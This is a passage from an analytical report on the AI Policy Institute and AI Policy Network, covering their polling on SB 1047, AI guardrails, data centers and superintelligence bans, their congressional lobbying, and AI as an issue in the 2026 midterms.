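Support for the bill barely changed when Ball helped to write the question, which is strong evidence that AIPI had not manufactured that support. When respondents read arguments for and against the bill, however, supporters led by 54 points in AIPI's August poll and by only 26 in the joint poll. The amendments or the different sample may explain some of that change, but the most likely reason is that respondents to the joint poll read a better case against the bill. The lead shrank again, to 48% against 33%,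 when the question named prominent people on each side.

Working with Ball was a good answer to the critics and more useful than another poll by AIPI alone. The blogger Scott Alexander, who supported the bill, called it an "adversarial collaboration" in *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* on Astral Codex Ten.

The legislature passed SB 1047 by large majorities in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security. Alexander, drawing on anonymous supporters of the bill, suspected that Newsom's wealthy technology donors had mattered more. A simpler explanation for why public support counted for so little is that 47% of respondents in AIPI's July poll said a representative's support for the bill would make no difference to their vote.

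## Lobbying Congress and polling on control of AI, 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the AI Policy Network (AIPN) reported federal lobbying for the first time. According to his Manifund profile, Colson leads AIPN's work with Congress and federal agencies, and his research at the AI Policy Institute "has helped shape bipartisan legislation" on frontier AI. The profile doesn't name the legislation, so that claim is hard to check.

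Colson became less prominent. Mark Beall, AIPN's president of government affairs and a former director of AI policy at the Pentagon, did much of the public speaking. AIPI's list of recent achievements in its 2026 Manifund appeal included Beall's testimony to Congress and an article he co-wrote for the New York Post, but nothing Colson had said. The two organisations' texts from these years show what Colson was willing to publish through them, but they are weaker evidence of his own opinions than his quoted remarks from 2023 and 2024.

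### Two organisations with the same leaders

AIPN is a 501(c)(4), a type of non-profit that may make lobbying its main activity. Unlike gifts to AIPI, gifts to AIPN aren't tax-deductible. AIPI describes Colson on its website as running AIPN "separately".

The two organisations are legally and financially separate, but much less so in practice. Colson heads both, and Beall, Starr and the researcher Daniel Eth have held senior posts at both. Starr wrote in 2025 that AIPI also provides "support for AIPN's efforts". AIPI now calls itself "independent", but it is not independent of lobbyists.

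The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling*, a release about two polls from early 2026, shows the overlap clearly. It quotes Beall, under his AIPN title, on what "our polling" shows and why "we need AI legislation now". AIPI surveyed 2,830 likely voters in ten toss-up House districts and 3,969 in eight states with competitive Senate races. In both polls, 81% preferred guardrails to no regulation. Polling these races followed AIPI's 2023 plan for influence, since politicians in close races have the most reason to care what voters think. But AIPI combined the ten districts, which had an average of 283 respondents each, so the 81% result is weak evidence of opinion in any one district.

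The two organisations also raise money differently. Starr reported that AIPN had received $629,000 in a year and pledges of another $125,000, all from individuals, and that it needed $1.17 million for 2025. One donor, Jesse Richardson, gave $100,000 through Manifund.

AIPI relies more on a single institution, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is funded mostly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. In its appeal, AIPI attributes about $2.3 million over twelve months to the fund, but the two grants it lists total $1.635 million, so the larger figure probably includes individual donors. AIPI spent $1.12 million in 2025 and budgeted $3.87 million for 2026.

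### What AIPN lobbied for

Skyline Capitol's *Lobbying Registration* (2025) took effect on 15 April 2025. Skyline, a Washington lobbying firm, said its work for AIPN would cover the promise and dangers of transformative AI, and it listed "uncontrolled superintelligence" as a source of extreme risk to the public. Its lobbyists for this work were Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, and two former Republican aides, Clay White and Liam Anderson. Choosing lobbyists with Republican ties was sensible when Republicans controlled both chambers.

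Stewart's connections grew even more useful in October, when he became chair of the AI team at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, according to the institute's *AFPI Launches Artificial Intelligence Team* (2025). Dean Ball, the critic of SB 1047 who had helped Colson write a poll, joined the same team as a visiting fellow.

AIPN's own staff lobbied on a wider agenda. Legis1, a service that summarises lobbying filings, lists preparedness for AGI, testing of advanced models, the readiness of defense and intelligence agencies, nonproliferation (keeping dangerous models from spreading), antitrust, and liability for harm. Antitrust is relevant because rival companies that agree to slow down for safety could break competition law. Starr's appeal adds security rules for data centers and transparency requirements for developers. Legis1 also mentions pending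 bills that fit the agenda, but it matched them itself, so their inclusion is not evidence that AIPN lobbied for any of them.

AIPN reported $264,000 of in-house lobbying for the first three quarters of 2025, nearly half of it in the third. Skyline had reported another $85,000 by then, and its total for the year was $130,000, according to Congress.wiki. Together they reported at least $394,000 for 2025, not counting any in-house spending in the fourth quarter.

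That is a small budget for national politics. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, a guide to the groups involved in AI politics, put spending by AI-focused super PACs in the 2026 midterms at $72.3 million, more than 180 times as much. (Super PACs are committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections.)

AIPN relied on conversation instead. Starr wrote that over the previous year it had held more than two dozen private events with members of Congress, usually dinners, about half with each party. AIPI later counted over 30 members who had publicly discussed AGI, superintelligence or loss of control without dismissing the subject, up from very few at the start of 2025. AIPI claimed "substantial credit for a sizable portion of this shift".

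The claim is plausible, since few lobbyists talked about these subjects so directly. But AI systems also improved quickly in those months, and other groups and some company executives gave similar warnings. To judge AIPN's contribution, one would need to know which of the 30 had attended the dinners and how many other guests said nothing afterward.

### Beall's national security argument

In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk to AI researchers and officials, Beall (2025) responded to the objection about China that Colson had handled badly in 2023. He argued that America is in two races at once. The first is with China, for economic and military supremacy, and the second is "humanity against time", to learn how to control superintelligence before somebody builds it. He wanted America to win the first "without triggering disaster in the second".

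His programme had three parts:

- **Protect:** tighter export controls, better security at AI companies, limits on publishing the most powerful models, and research into keeping AI under control.
- **Promote:** faster military use of AI, more power plants and data centers, and sales of American AI to allies.
- **Prepare:** classified tests for loss of control, more openness between companies and government, and a "grand bargain" with China.

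Beall added that the government should plan for nationalising AI development if it came to threaten the constitutional order.

Beall gave a much better reply than Colson. He agreed that China is a dangerous rival but explained that beating it isn't enough, because a system that nobody can control also threatens the country that builds it. The weak point is that both races use the same chips, engineers and models, so much of what Beall wanted to promote would also bring superintelligence closer. He did not explain how America could speed up one race without speeding up the other, or how either country could check that the other was keeping to a treaty.

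### The June 2026 survey

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an unsigned report by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), returned to the choice between guardrails, a ban and no rules. AIPI surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June through opt-in web panels, whose members volunteer to take surveys. The 4.2-point margin of error doesn't account for the possibility that people who join such panels think differently about technology from other voters. AIPI had checked its method in 2023 by paying YouGov to repeat some of its questions, and reported that the results were close.

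| Choice | All voters | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% to 8% | 82% to 7% | 77% to 9% |
| Guardrails or a ban | 66% to 21% | 64% to 26% | 69% to 18% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% | 73% to 11% | 56% to 24% |

These results are good evidence for Colson's "third path". Guardrails beat both alternatives easily, and most voters would rather have a ban than no rules at all. The ban would prohibit building systems more powerful than today's until research showed they would be safe.

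However, AIPI described the guardrails very generously. Companies would have to prevent their models "from being used to create bioweapons and from evading human control". If guardrails could guarantee that, there would be little reason to want a ban. But in the same report, AIPI summarises the case for regulation, whose supporters argue that keeping AI under human control "remains an unsolved problem". Some of the 66% who chose these guardrails might prefer a ban if they thought nobody yet knew how to build them.

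AIPI also put three statements about control to the same voters:

- 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch".
- 84% agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should ensure somebody addresses it.
- 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, and 8% disagreed.

The last of these amounts to a conditional ban on superintelligence. At least 48% of respondents must have both agreed with it and preferred guardrails to a ban (82 + 66 − 100). The two answers are compatible, because a company could build a system more powerful than today's without building one smarter than humans. But respondents heard no opposing arguments, so these figures are probably too high.

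AIPI wrote that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached". This is wrong about the three choices in the table. The full wording, in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), describes the options without any argument against guardrails. AIPI did include opposing arguments when it asked about single proposals, and support was still high:

- 71% supported and 13% opposed a bill to require safety tests before release.
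- 69% supported and 14% opposed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect employees who report dangers.
- 64% supported and 17% opposed a permanent legal basis for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government office that tests AI models.
- 59% supported and 23% opposed government testing for national security risks.

AIPI asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%, so no single phrase can have produced the majority. The results don't show how much voters would give up for oversight. AIPI wrote all eight versions and described the drawbacks only in vague terms, such as "red tape" and slower innovation, never as a higher price or a delayed medicine. A sharper objection may have more effect. When AIPI asked about shared international standards and included opponents' warning that China would carry on "without restrictions", support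 was only 55%, and 49% among Republicans.

AIPI called partisan differences "negligible" and put the widest gap at 11 points, on export controls. But in its results, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans preferred a ban to no regulation, a gap of 17 points. Smaller gaps are hard to interpret because the AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) list 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans, and with groups that size a difference of less than about ten points could easily be chance. On the main question, majorities of both parties preferred guardrails to either alternative.

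Views differed more by age than by party. Among voters under 35, 41% were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those 65 and over. Half of the under-35 group preferred mandatory government review of new models to voluntary review, compared with 65% of all voters.

The survey also covered preemption, meaning a federal law that stops states from making their own rules. Only 16% wanted to bar states from regulating AI, while 20% would let states set their own rules and 50% would let them do so "until Congress passes federal legislation". AIPI added the last two groups and concluded that 70% want states to keep some authority. It could equally have added the first and last groups and concluded that 66% would accept an end to state regulation once Congress had acted. The result is strong evidence that respondents oppose blocking state laws while there are no federal ones,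 but hardly any evidence that they oppose a federal law that replaces them. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of AI* (2026) also reports "overwhelming bipartisan opposition" to preemption in three polls from 2025.

### Data centers and the effect of the alternative

AIPI's questions about data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run AI, show most clearly how people's answers depend on the alternative they are offered. AIPI always used the same wording for one option, a ban on building new data centers in the respondent's community.

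| Alternative to the ban | Ban | Allow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers with no AI-specific rules | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| Data centers with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% | 15% |

If people answered consistently, about 38% oppose a local data center with or without guardrails, another 19% oppose it only without them, and 21% would accept it even without them. Adding guardrails raised acceptance from 21% to 47%, with 19 points coming from people who had been opposed and 7 from people who had been unsure.

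The AI Policy Institute overstated this result in *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached*, claiming "majority support" for data centers with guardrails when support was 47%. It also wrote that 72% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans (76% in the full report) would accept one. Those figures come from a third question, in which the only alternative was a data center without rules, so respondents could not reject the data center altogether. When they could choose a ban, Democrats split 44% to 44%, and Republicans favored the data center by 54% to 29%.

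It is also unclear what changed people's minds. The guardrails included safety rules and job protections, such as retraining for workers, but nothing about electricity bills, water or noise, which are common local complaints.

Towns can't make this choice, because a local council can refuse a data center but can't write national safety rules for the AI inside it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports that 61% of 1,320 adults surveyed in June and July 2026 opposed a data center near their home, up 12 points in four months. That is close to AIPI's 57%, so voters who hear nothing about guardrails seem to assume there won't be any.

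### A pause and a ban on superintelligence

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a law that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human cognition and can resist attempts to shut it down. It would also halt work on other advanced AI until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. Common Dreams reported that 68% of voters supported the proposal and 25% opposed it in a survey of over 1,300 likely voters by the polling firm Data for Progress. Support was 72% among Democrats and 63% among Republicans.

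This looks very different from the 21% who chose a ban over guardrails in June. Three months of alarming news may explain part of the gap, but the options respondents were given probably explain most of it. Data for Progress asked a yes-or-no question that didn't offer a milder law, and in June 63% had already chosen a ban when the only other option was no regulation. The Sanders and Casar pause would also end in guardrails, so people who wanted guardrails could support it.

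The 68% figure is more useful to a member of Congress voting on the bill, while AIPI's figures, which show more support for guardrails, are a better guide for someone deciding what kind of bill to write.

### Salience in the 2026 midterms

AIPI admitted in 2023 that AI was less salient than other political issues, but this was out of date by November 2026. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites from Politico, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. However, the question combined two subjects, and a voter can call several issues major at once.

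Open-ended questions gave a much lower figure, as AI had come to matter to many voters but was the top issue for few. In June, the Napolitan News Service's *Survey Of 2,000 Registered Voters* (2026) asked people to name the most important political issue in their own words. The economy came first with 32%. AI had no category of its own, and all "other" issues totaled 6%, although some people who worry about AI and jobs may have answered "economy".

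The results for candidates are harder to interpret. A super PAC network that opposes most AI regulation lost all three competitive general-election races it entered, and two groups that campaigned against the industry's allies saw all 11 of their targets lose. But most of those targets were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and as Gage warns, the effect of the spending is hard to separate from the swing to Democrats. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, won a House seat with support from a network that had received $40 million from Anthropic, which had pressed him to soften the bill.

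Local ballots are the clearest evidence, because people voted on the issue itself. Voters opposed data centers in 40 of 41 measures across ten states. Politicians now have good reason to fear voters over AI, as AIPI hoped in 2023. So far, though, voters have pressed hardest over where companies may build data centers, while Colson's organisations are most concerned with whether anyone can control the AI systems those companies develop.
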